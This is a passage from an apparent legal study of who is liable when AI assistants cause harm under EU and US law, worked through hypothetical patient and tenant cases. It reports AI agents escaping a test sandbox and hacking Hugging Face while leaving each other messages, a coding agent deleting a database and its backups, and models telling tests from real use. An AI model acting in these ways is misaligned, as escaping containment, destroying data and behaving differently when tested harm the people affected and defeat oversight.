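They also assume that the developer no longer controls the modified model. That is true when an integrator downloads the weights, but in the patient's case the developer runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers. Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or can still supply updates. While it has control, it cannot escape liability by proving that a software defect arose after launch. The developer might cite the recitals, under which making an integration technically possible does not amount to consent. But selling a fine-tuning service goes well beyond making integration possible, so a developer may be more exposed to liability for a hosted model than for a downloaded one.

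If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. If the patient's damages are €40,000, she can collect the full amount from any one of them, but only once. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. If the integrator is bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss and the patient is still paid in full. The Directive also bars a company from reducing what it owes her because a third party contributed to the harm.

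Under Article 15 of the Directive, no contract or national law may limit or exclude liability towards the injured person, so a disclaimer in the app's terms does not affect the patient's claim under the Directive. But the integrator and the developer can agree between themselves who bears the cost. Software suppliers often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If those fees were €6,000, an integrator that has paid the patient €40,000 recovers only €6,000 from the developer, even if the defect was entirely in the model. A small integrator can rarely negotiate a large developer's standard terms. The loss may therefore stay with a company that cannot repair the model, unless the patient sues the developer directly, in which case the cap does not apply.

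The Directive expressly allows one such arrangement, in which an integrator waives its recourse against the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Such an enterprise, counting linked companies, has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. A start-up that supplies a drug-interaction module could qualify, but the developers of the leading models could not. Even if the integrator waives its recourse, the patient can still sue the start-up.

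### When fine-tuning creates a new manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. This makes little difference to the patient's integrator, which is already a manufacturer, but it could determine whether a company that only fine-tunes a model and resells it is liable.

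The Commission's threshold for modifiers under the AI Act is one third of the original training computation. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 10^25 operations to train. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 operations. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, but it could be enough to remove a warning about blood thinners.

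Hacker and Holweg make the same criticism, noting that someone can disable a model's safeguards by altering its weights with very little computation. They would keep the one-third threshold but add a review of how the change affects risk. Under their test, a new system prompt would usually not count as substantial, but fine-tuning on biased or risky data would, however little computation it takes. They also argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically become a new manufacturer under the Directive, because the Directive relies on product safety law to define "substantial" and the AI Act is product safety law.

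A rule based on computation would be simple, but it cannot settle civil liability, because the Commission's guidelines are non-binding and concern duties towards regulators. The AI Act defines a substantial modification for AI systems, and it is unclear whether that definition extends to models. If product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the Product Liability Directive supplies its own test, which does not mention computation. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

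A developer that sells fine-tuning knows that customers will change how the model performs. Because of the word "foresee", the more carefully the developer's risk assessment describes those changes, the harder it is to call them substantial and treat the customer as the new manufacturer.

### Two American theories

American law has no equivalent of the Directive, so claimants have had to fit the companies in the chain into older legal categories. Two rulings show how this can work. In each, the judge ruled before trial, taking the claimant's allegations as true and deciding only whether they could support a claim.

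Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, where the company's founders had previously developed a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim against Google as a component supplier proceed. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and the integration created a defect that caused the harm.

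Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. The judge found these allegations sufficient for Google to be sued as a component maker. Google would not have been one if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge, because Garcia cited internal Google research on the dangers of its own earlier model. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided the claims.

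An American patient could use the first form of the component theory without most of these difficulties, because the developer in her case openly supplies the model inside the assistant. The second form would be harder to use, because it requires the developer to have taken a substantial part in integrating the model. The Florida court distinguished an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker and had still not taken a substantial part in integrating them. A developer that sells every customer the same access is even less involved in integration than that company was.

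The Product Liability Directive does not help the applicant, because discrimination alone is not damage that it covers. The second ruling is closer to his case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received only rejections, one of them at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Federal employment laws prohibit discrimination by employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software company can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates.

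The judge's main reason for covering vendors was that otherwise there could be intentional discrimination for which nobody is liable. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers do not know, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor is not covered either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. But she said a company that makes spreadsheets is not an agent of an employer who uses one to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

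In that ruling, the judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but kept his claim that its tools had a disproportionate effect on people like him. The case is still running. In June 2026, a judge again refused to dismiss claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

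On this reasoning, the company that built the landlord's screening tool seems to be in Workday's position. The *Mobley* ruling interprets employment law, but in *Louis v. SafeRent* (2023) a federal court in Massachusetts allowed tenants to sue a screening company directly under housing law. The developer of the underlying model is harder to classify. It resembles the spreadsheet company in that the landlord delegated nothing to it. But its model reads the applications and forms the ranking, whereas a spreadsheet sorts by a rule the user chose.

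Hacker and Holweg note that the EU's discrimination directives also do not specify who is liable in an AI supply chain. In their view, the developer of an unmodified model should be jointly liable with the deployer if the model produces the discriminatory output. The applicant's integrator only wrote instructions, so on that view the applicant might be able to hold the developer liable if he could show that the bias came from the model.

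### Open-weight models released outside commerce

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the patient's integrator had downloaded its model from a university that gave the weights away, the university would not be liable, but the integrator and the insurer would be liable for the whole product, including the free model, because they put it on the market. Little would change for the patient, except that she could claim compensation from one fewer company.

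But many open-weight models come from companies, and a free download can still be commercial. The European Union states in the recitals that posting software on an open repository does not count as marketing it, unless done in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The recitals do not cover a company that gives away the weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service. That looks commercial, and a court would have good reason to rule that it is, but developers will argue the opposite.

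A developer may also fail to meet the exception's requirement that the software be open source. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses or exclude very large companies. Weights are also not source code in the ordinary sense, and many developers publish them without the training code or data.

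The exception most harms people who use a model directly rather than through a business. If the patient had run the university's model on her own laptop and asked it the same question, she would have had no manufacturer to sue under the Directive. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people in this position, but they do not have to.

### Harm done during testing

A model can also harm people before anyone has sold it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Axios' *OpenAI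 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release.

OpenAI trained the model that broke into Hugging Face, ran it and controlled the test, so there is no chain of companies in this case. Even so, Hugging Face could not at first identify the company responsible. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, but did not know which model was behind it, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI came forward five days later.

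The Product Liability Directive would be of little use even if the same thing happened in 2027. A company is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A model kept for internal research has not been placed on the market. A product is put into service when it is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company's own testing is arguably such a use, since the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that develop products for themselves, but a test run on American servers would not be a use in the EU. Hugging Face could not claim in any case, because the Directive compensates only natural persons.

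That leaves a claim for fault under national law, and OpenAI's account would be the main evidence. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this behaviour was. They rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. In its technical report, quoted by Axios, OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. A claimant would rely on that admission, and OpenAI would answer that negligence depends on what a careful developer would have done knowing what OpenAI knew in early July.

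## Which failures and which harms the law recognises

Once the patient has found a company to sue, she must show a failure that the law recognises and a kind of harm that it compensates. Under Article 7 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the failure is a defect, which means the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, "people" here means the public at large, so it makes no difference how much this patient trusted the app.

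### Is one wrong answer a defect?

This definition is easy to apply to a ladder with a cracked rung, but harder to apply to an assistant that answers 999 out of 1,000 questions about blood thinners and painkillers correctly and one patient's question incorrectly. Developers already point to their models' good answers. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

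English judges reached different answers to a similar problem under the 1985 directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, many of them before any test could identify infected bags. The judge held that each infected bag was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that it was irrelevant whether the producer could have avoided the infection. *Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned metal hip implants that shed debris. The judge held that a tendency to fail is not in itself a defect, since every artificial hip can fail. The claimants had to show that this design was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and the judge compared its failure rate with that of other hips.

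The hip seems the better comparison. An infected bag differs from the other bags, but every member of the insurer uses the same software, and it produces wrong answers in the same way as right ones. Any defect would therefore be in the assistant itself, because of its rate of dangerous answers. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice similarly let courts treat every pacemaker in a series with an abnormal risk of failure as defective, without proof that the particular device was faulty. Under this approach, the patient does not have to explain the one answer she received, but she does have to show that the rate was too high.

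The result then depends on what the assistant is compared with. The insurer would compare it with a tired pharmacist or no advice at all, while the patient would choose an ordinary drug-interaction database, which flags this pair of drugs every time. Suppose members ask 200,000 such questions a year. At one error in 1,000, the assistant gives 200 dangerous answers. If connecting it to the database would have cut the rate to one in 100,000, the integrator could have avoided 198 of them.

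Nobody is entitled to perfect medical advice, and if every error counted as a defect, insurers might withdraw assistants that prevent more bleeds than they cause. But people can reasonably expect fewer errors where the danger is serious and the precaution is easy to take. On this view, the assistant could be wrong about an interaction that researchers described last month without being defective, but a wrong answer about a combination that the package leaflets warn against would be much harder to excuse.

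One item in Article 7 could help the patient a great deal. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. An insurer that advertises a drug-interaction checker has arguably sold such a product. The insurer would reply that most members use the assistant to ask about their bills, so preventing damage is not its very purpose.

### Warnings, updates and learning

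A court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Even if the terms of use say that the assistant is for insurance questions only, the integrator had good reason to expect that someone would ask about her medication, because it had connected the assistant to the members' medication records.

Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A small line saying that answers may be inaccurate therefore doesn't excuse the company if its assistant confidently gives a dangerous yes. Declining to discuss medicines and giving a pharmacist's number would be different, because that changes what the product does.

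The court normally judges a product's safety as of the day it went on the market or, if the manufacturer keeps control of it after that, the day that control ends. The integrator can update the assistant at any time, so the court would take into account a warning that regulators issued after launch but before the patient asked her question. The court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after launch affects safety, which matters if the assistant adapts to its conversations with members.

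Suppose the integrator adds a warning about blood thinners a week after the patient's injury. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better version appears later, so the update alone does not prove a defect. But a recall or another "relevant intervention relating to product safety" counts as a circumstance in assessing defectiveness. A company that announces a fix as a safety measure may therefore help claimants more than one that makes the same change quietly, which gives companies an unfortunate incentive not to announce safety fixes.

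### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11(1)(e), a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The relevant period runs from launch until the product leaves the manufacturer's control. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the rest of the industry ignored it.

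The defence looks weak against the patient's claim. Language models are known to sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and the drug interaction is in the textbooks. The integrator could also have found the problem by asking the question repeatedly. If a wrong answer appears once in 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.999^*n*, which falls to about 5% at 3,000 runs. Software can easily do that many. The integrator could object that nobody can test every possible question, but the defence depends on whether discovery was possible, and the effort required is a matter for negligence.

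How broadly to describe the defect is a harder question. Everyone knew about the defect if it is that models make mistakes, but probably nobody did if it is that this model approves this painkiller when the question mentions a knee. The judge in the blood case held that producers lose the defence once they know of the risk, even if they cannot tell which bags are infected. Applied to AI, that ruling would allow the defence only for new kinds of failure.

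In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code could make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Before then, an integrator might reasonably have argued that nobody could have discovered this effect. Since then, a company that fine-tunes a model on one subject has been on notice to test it on others. The Directive's recitals go further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But the Directive still allows the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, so courts will have to decide how far it applies to AI.

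The answer may also depend on where the patient lives. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the 1985 directive. States can introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of products, and must show that each is proportionate and in the public interest.

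### What careful companies would have done

A fault claim concerns the company's conduct, and a careful company can still sell a defective product. The patient would therefore usually plead defect first. But she needs a fault claim against a defendant the Directive does not make liable, such as a clinic that used someone else's branded assistant.

A careful developer can expect users to ask a general-purpose model about medicines, even though it cannot foresee every product built on the model. It would test the model on common drug interactions and tell its customers about the weaknesses it found. If it sells fine-tuning, it would also check whether a small amount of training on customer-service conversations removes safety warnings. Its best defence is that it told the integrator about this risk and the integrator ignored the risk.

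The integrator is the most exposed to liability, because it knew the assistant would answer members who had real prescriptions. A careful integrator would ask the model the same drug questions many times before and after fine-tuning, connect the assistant to a drug-interaction database, and instruct it to refer risky cases to a pharmacist. After launch, the integrator would review samples of conversations.

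The insurer cannot inspect the model's weights, but it can ask for the test results, have its own pharmacists try the assistant, and act when members complain. Oscar Health's testing and reviews suggest such checks are practical, so an insurer that did none of them would struggle to argue that they were impractical.

Defendants will also argue that they owed no duty. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The patient has an easier case because no one else's crime came between the answer and her injury.

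### The American tests for a defective design

American product liability is mostly state law, and states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raine family relies on this test (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only if jurors can judge the product's safety from everyday experience, and ordinary people may have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be.

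The second test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Suppose the drug-interaction database costs $50,000 a year and prevents 198 dangerous answers in that time. If one such answer in 50 leads to a bleed costing $30,000, the database prevents about four bleeds, which would have cost nearly $120,000. The integrator would reply that the database also produces false alarms and discourages people from taking medicines they need. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

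The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Claimants often combine theories this way because the same facts may support one but not another.

### Is the harm in the design or the words?

Before applying either test, an American court may have to decide whether the claim is about a product, because courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed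 for might also be a product. The patient would argue that the assistant is more like a chart than the mushroom book, and the insurer would argue the opposite.

In the litigation over social media addiction, judges have dealt with this problem by separating a platform's design from the posts it carries. In a 2023 federal order summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the judge rejected the companies' "all or nothing" argument that their platforms cannot be products, and examined individual features instead. The judge let claims over weak age checks and parental controls proceed, but not those over algorithms that recommend other people's posts.

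The first trial in the parallel California state cases, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, ended in March 2026. The claimant said that the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her addicted. The jury found the companies negligent in how they designed the platforms and in failing to warn about the dangers, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) reported that the jury awarded her $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

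In the *Garcia* case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the same distinction to a chatbot. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such design choices.

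The distinction is awkward for the patient because a single sentence harmed her. In an American court, she would do better to argue that the integrator left out a drug-interaction check and told the assistant to keep its answers brief. Two pending cases over ChatGPT's health advice may test this approach. In one, a pastor is suing over a blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The other concerns a schedule for reducing a woman's anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

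Companies also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge let the company rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, in a Supreme Court case about social media, of whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to decide what to remove. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects that this analysis was cursory. The objection has some force, because people use chatbots to read about politics and religion much as they use books. But even if the output is speech, companies are not immune, because American law already holds people liable for some speech, such as defamation and a doctor's negligent advice.

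Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act offers narrower protection, preventing courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A chatbot's developer has difficulty relying on it because the developer's own model composes the answer. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that the law might not cover such output, and that AI companies have relied more on the First Amendment. An insurer could try to argue that the developer's model is the "someone else", but this argument seems weaker for an integrator that fine-tuned the model and wrote its instructions.

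Even a company with a good Section 230 defence may have to go through a trial before it can appeal. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeals from rulings denying it immunity in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), because it did not yet have jurisdiction.

Whether chatbots are products remains open. *Garcia* settled, so no appeals court will review that ruling. In the consolidated California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. In another case, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Courts will have more chances to decide, as eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits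 Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### The harms that the Directive covers

A defective product leads to compensation under the Product Liability Directive only if it causes a type of damage listed in Article 6.

| Damage | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Death or personal injury | The patient's stomach bleed | Psychological harm must be medically recognised |
| Damage to property | A home assistant turns off the heating in winter and the pipes burst | Excludes the defective product itself, a product damaged by a component that its manufacturer built in or authorised, and property used only for work |
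| Destruction or corruption of data | An AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Excludes data used for professional purposes |

The patient's injury is on the list, so she can claim for the resulting financial losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages. She can also claim for pain and suffering as far as national law allows.

The exclusion of professional data matters because businesses use AI agents so much. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) mention a coding agent running on Claude that deleted a company's database and all its backups. The company could not claim under the Directive, nor could a self-employed programmer who lost client files. Kumar and colleagues also point out that India's consumer law excludes free services, so it might not cover a patient who used a free chatbot.

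The applicant has lost a chance at a flat, which is not on the list. The recitals confirm that discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, he would have an injury on the list, but he would still have the difficult task of persuading a court that a biased ranking is a lack of safety. Damage to reputation is not on the list either, so a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal has the same problem.

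### Laws for the applicant and the defamed person

The Directive leaves other laws intact, and equality law suits the applicant best. In housing, EU law prohibits discrimination based on sex and ethnic origin but largely leaves age, disability and religion to national law. The applicant does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. A neutral criterion, such as the number of times someone has moved, can be indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the landlord cannot justify it. Equality law also eases the applicant's burden of proof.

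The applicant may also have a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial or non-material damage caused by a breach of that law. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sued Austria's postal company because it had used an algorithm to infer which political party he probably favoured. The Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. The applicant could therefore claim for distress even if he cannot prove that he would have got the flat.

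The applicant would first need to identify a breach. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If the landlord read only the ten applications at the top of the ranking, the applicant has a good argument that the ranking decided his case. His argument is weaker if the landlord read every application and gave the rank little weight.

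A person whom a chatbot has defamed can sue under national defamation law. In most American cases, the claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact to somebody else with some degree of fault, and usually that it caused damage. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's disclaimers. Walters had also failed to show fault or damage. The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI more than they would help the patient's insurer under the Directive.

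OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230 in that case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests this was because testing the defence could have led to a ruling that AI output is not speech. OpenAI would then have lost its First Amendment defence too.

European courts may be more receptive. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from spreading a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The privacy group noyb relied on that rule in a 2025 complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his children.

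A more recent American claimant has got further than Walters did. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed against Google over its Bard chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Before any evidence had been exchanged, the judge declined to rule out that the chatbot could understand its own programming. Language models can produce plausible but false accounts of how they work, so Starbuck will need stronger evidence of deliberate bias than the chatbot's output.

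## Proving that the model caused the harm

Suppose the patient has shown that the assistant was defective because the integrator left out a drug-interaction check. She still has to prove that the missing check caused her stomach bleed. The Product Liability Directive requires a causal link between the defect and the damage, but largely leaves national law to define that link.

### From the company's choice to the injury

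Her case depends on three links, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What the patient has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the company's choice to the output | With the check in place, the assistant would not have approved the painkiller | Tests of the system |
| From the output to her act | If the assistant had warned her, she would not have taken the painkiller | Her testimony, messages and receipts |
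| From her act to the injury | Without the painkiller, she would not have bled | Her medical file and studies of other patients |

All three are subject to but-for causation, the test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's failure. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty sent him home without seeing him, and he died. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the watchman would have died even with proper treatment, so his widow lost her claim.

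Every injury has countless but-for causes. The patient would not have bled, for example, if her knee had never hurt. Courts therefore also require legal causation, called proximate causation in the United States, which limits liability to harms closely enough connected with the failure. They usually ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the risk that made the failure wrongful. The bleed meets this test because a drug-interaction check is there to prevent such bleeds. If the patient had instead slipped on the pharmacy steps while buying the painkiller, the missing check would be a but-for cause of her broken wrist, but the integrator would not be liable for that injury.

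Legal causation matters most between the model's output and the person's act, because the person chooses how to respond to the output. It is less of a problem between the act and the injury, because English and American courts make a defendant pay for the whole injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, for example because of a weak stomach.

### Replaying the question

The patient can test by experiment whether the company's choice caused the output, because an expert can send the assistant the same question as many times as the court wants. This is rarely possible with a human adviser, since nobody can repeatedly recreate the conditions under which, for example, a tired pharmacist gave advice.

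In a replay test, the expert runs the recorded input many times through the system that gave the wrong answer, and many times through a version with one change. The expert then compares how often the wrong answer appears. For the comparison to be about the patient's case, four things have to match the original conversation:

- The model version, including any fine-tuning. A newer version may have lost the fault or acquired a different one.
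- The instructions, from the developer as well as the integrator.
- The context, meaning everything else the model received, such as earlier messages, the medication record and any documents the system looked up. One earlier remark about a sensitive stomach could change the answer.
- The sampling settings. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one.

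All of this depends on logs and old versions that the companies hold. If any of these are missing, a replay is still evidence, but only about a system similar to the one the patient used.

The test setting should also resemble ordinary use. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A real message with its full context looks much more like ordinary use than a bare list of drug questions, but an expert should still check for giveaways such as a missing medication record or an impossible date.

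The expert can make a different change for each suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | Change to the system | Company that looks responsible if most errors disappear |
|---|---|---|
| There was no drug-interaction check | Add one | Integrator |
| Fine-tuning removed a warning | Use the original model with the same instructions | Integrator, and perhaps the developer if it knew of this risk and kept quiet |
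| An instruction discouraged referrals to a doctor | Delete the instruction | Integrator |
| The medication record listed the wrong drug | Correct the record | Whoever kept the record, probably the insurer |

The general-purpose model itself is harder to test this way, because the assistant cannot work without it. An expert could substitute another developer's model, but the two models would differ in thousands of ways, most of them unrelated to the alleged failure.

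The result depends partly on which change the expert tests. If the expert makes the assistant decline every question about medicines, all the wrong answers disappear, but the patient can rely on that result only if the law required the integrator to go that far. The expert should also choose the changes before testing begins, because testing 20 changes that do nothing gives about a 64% chance that at least one will look effective at the usual 5% level of significance. The pharmacists who mark the answers as right or wrong should not know which version produced them.

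The applicant's expert could use the same method, resubmitting his application many times with only his surname or birthplace changed and comparing the ranks. That would show whether the tool ranked him lower because of those details, but not whether the landlord would otherwise have given him the flat.

### What 12 wrong answers in 400 can prove

Suppose the assistant approves the painkiller in 12 of 400 replays, and in 3 of 400 with the check added. The integrator will point out that its assistant was right 97% of the time even without the check. That is relevant to whether the assistant was defective, but causation depends on how likely it is that the check would have prevented the wrong answer the patient got.

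The error rate fell from 3% to 0.75%, so the estimated share of wrong answers due to the missing check is (3% − 0.75%) / 3% = 75%. That is above 50%, the American and English standard of more likely than not, but the estimate rests on only 12 and 3 wrong answers in 400 replays each, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 93%. With 120 and 30 wrong answers in 4,000 replays each, the estimate would still be 75%, but the interval would narrow to about 63% to 83%. If the error rates held steady, about 1,300 replays of each version would raise the bottom of the interval to 50%. The extra runs cost very little compared with a trial, so a court should be suspicious of an expert who stopped at 400.

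A share of wrong answers is not quite the same as the probability that the missing check caused this one. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a given cause, when both did occur. They prove that, if nothing else distorts the comparison, this probability is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. Here RR is 3% / 0.75% = 4, which gives 75% again. The figure is exact if the cause never prevents the event, which in the patient's case means that adding the check never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

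The check could easily introduce new errors, because the database might contain an outdated entry or the extra text might make the model less accurate. The 75% figure is a minimum because it assumes that the three runs that fail with the check would also have failed without it. In that case, the check prevented 9 of the original 12 errors. If the check created one of the three, only two of the original errors remain, so it prevented 10 of 12, or 83%. If it created all three, it prevented all 12. A check that sometimes causes errors therefore strengthens the patient's case on causation, but it weakens her argument that the integrator should have installed it.

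It is easier to keep other factors from distorting the comparison in a replay test than in most medical research, because the expert decides which runs get the check. In the Danish study of blood thinners, patients and their doctors decided who took painkillers, and those who did may have differed from the other patients in other ways. The 55% probability that the painkiller caused the patient's bleed, which was derived from that study, is therefore a minimum only if the researchers adjusted for every important difference.

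On a fully repeatable system, an expert might reproduce the exact wrong answer and then repeat that run with the check added. A single rerun would not be conclusive, however, because any change to the input, even an irrelevant one, can alter the probabilities at every later step. The same random numbers may then produce a quite different answer, so many replays are better evidence than one. Evidence from inside the model might also help explain the error, but a replay test needs only the inputs and outputs.

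American courts already use similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which corresponds to a probability above 50%, and they describe this as a conservative reading of "more probable than not". *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites silicone breast implant litigation in which a federal court in California required claimants to show that the risk had doubled. A relative risk of 4 would meet that requirement, but it would probably not satisfy a German judge by itself, since a one-in-four chance that the check would have made no difference leaves plenty of room for doubt.

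Courts are also wary of deciding cases on statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this made it more likely that the company's bus was responsible, but did not prove it. A replay test seems stronger, because it tests the system that harmed the patient on the question she asked. But it still measures what usually happens, so a cautious judge will also want some evidence about the particular conversation.

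### When each link holds but the chain does not

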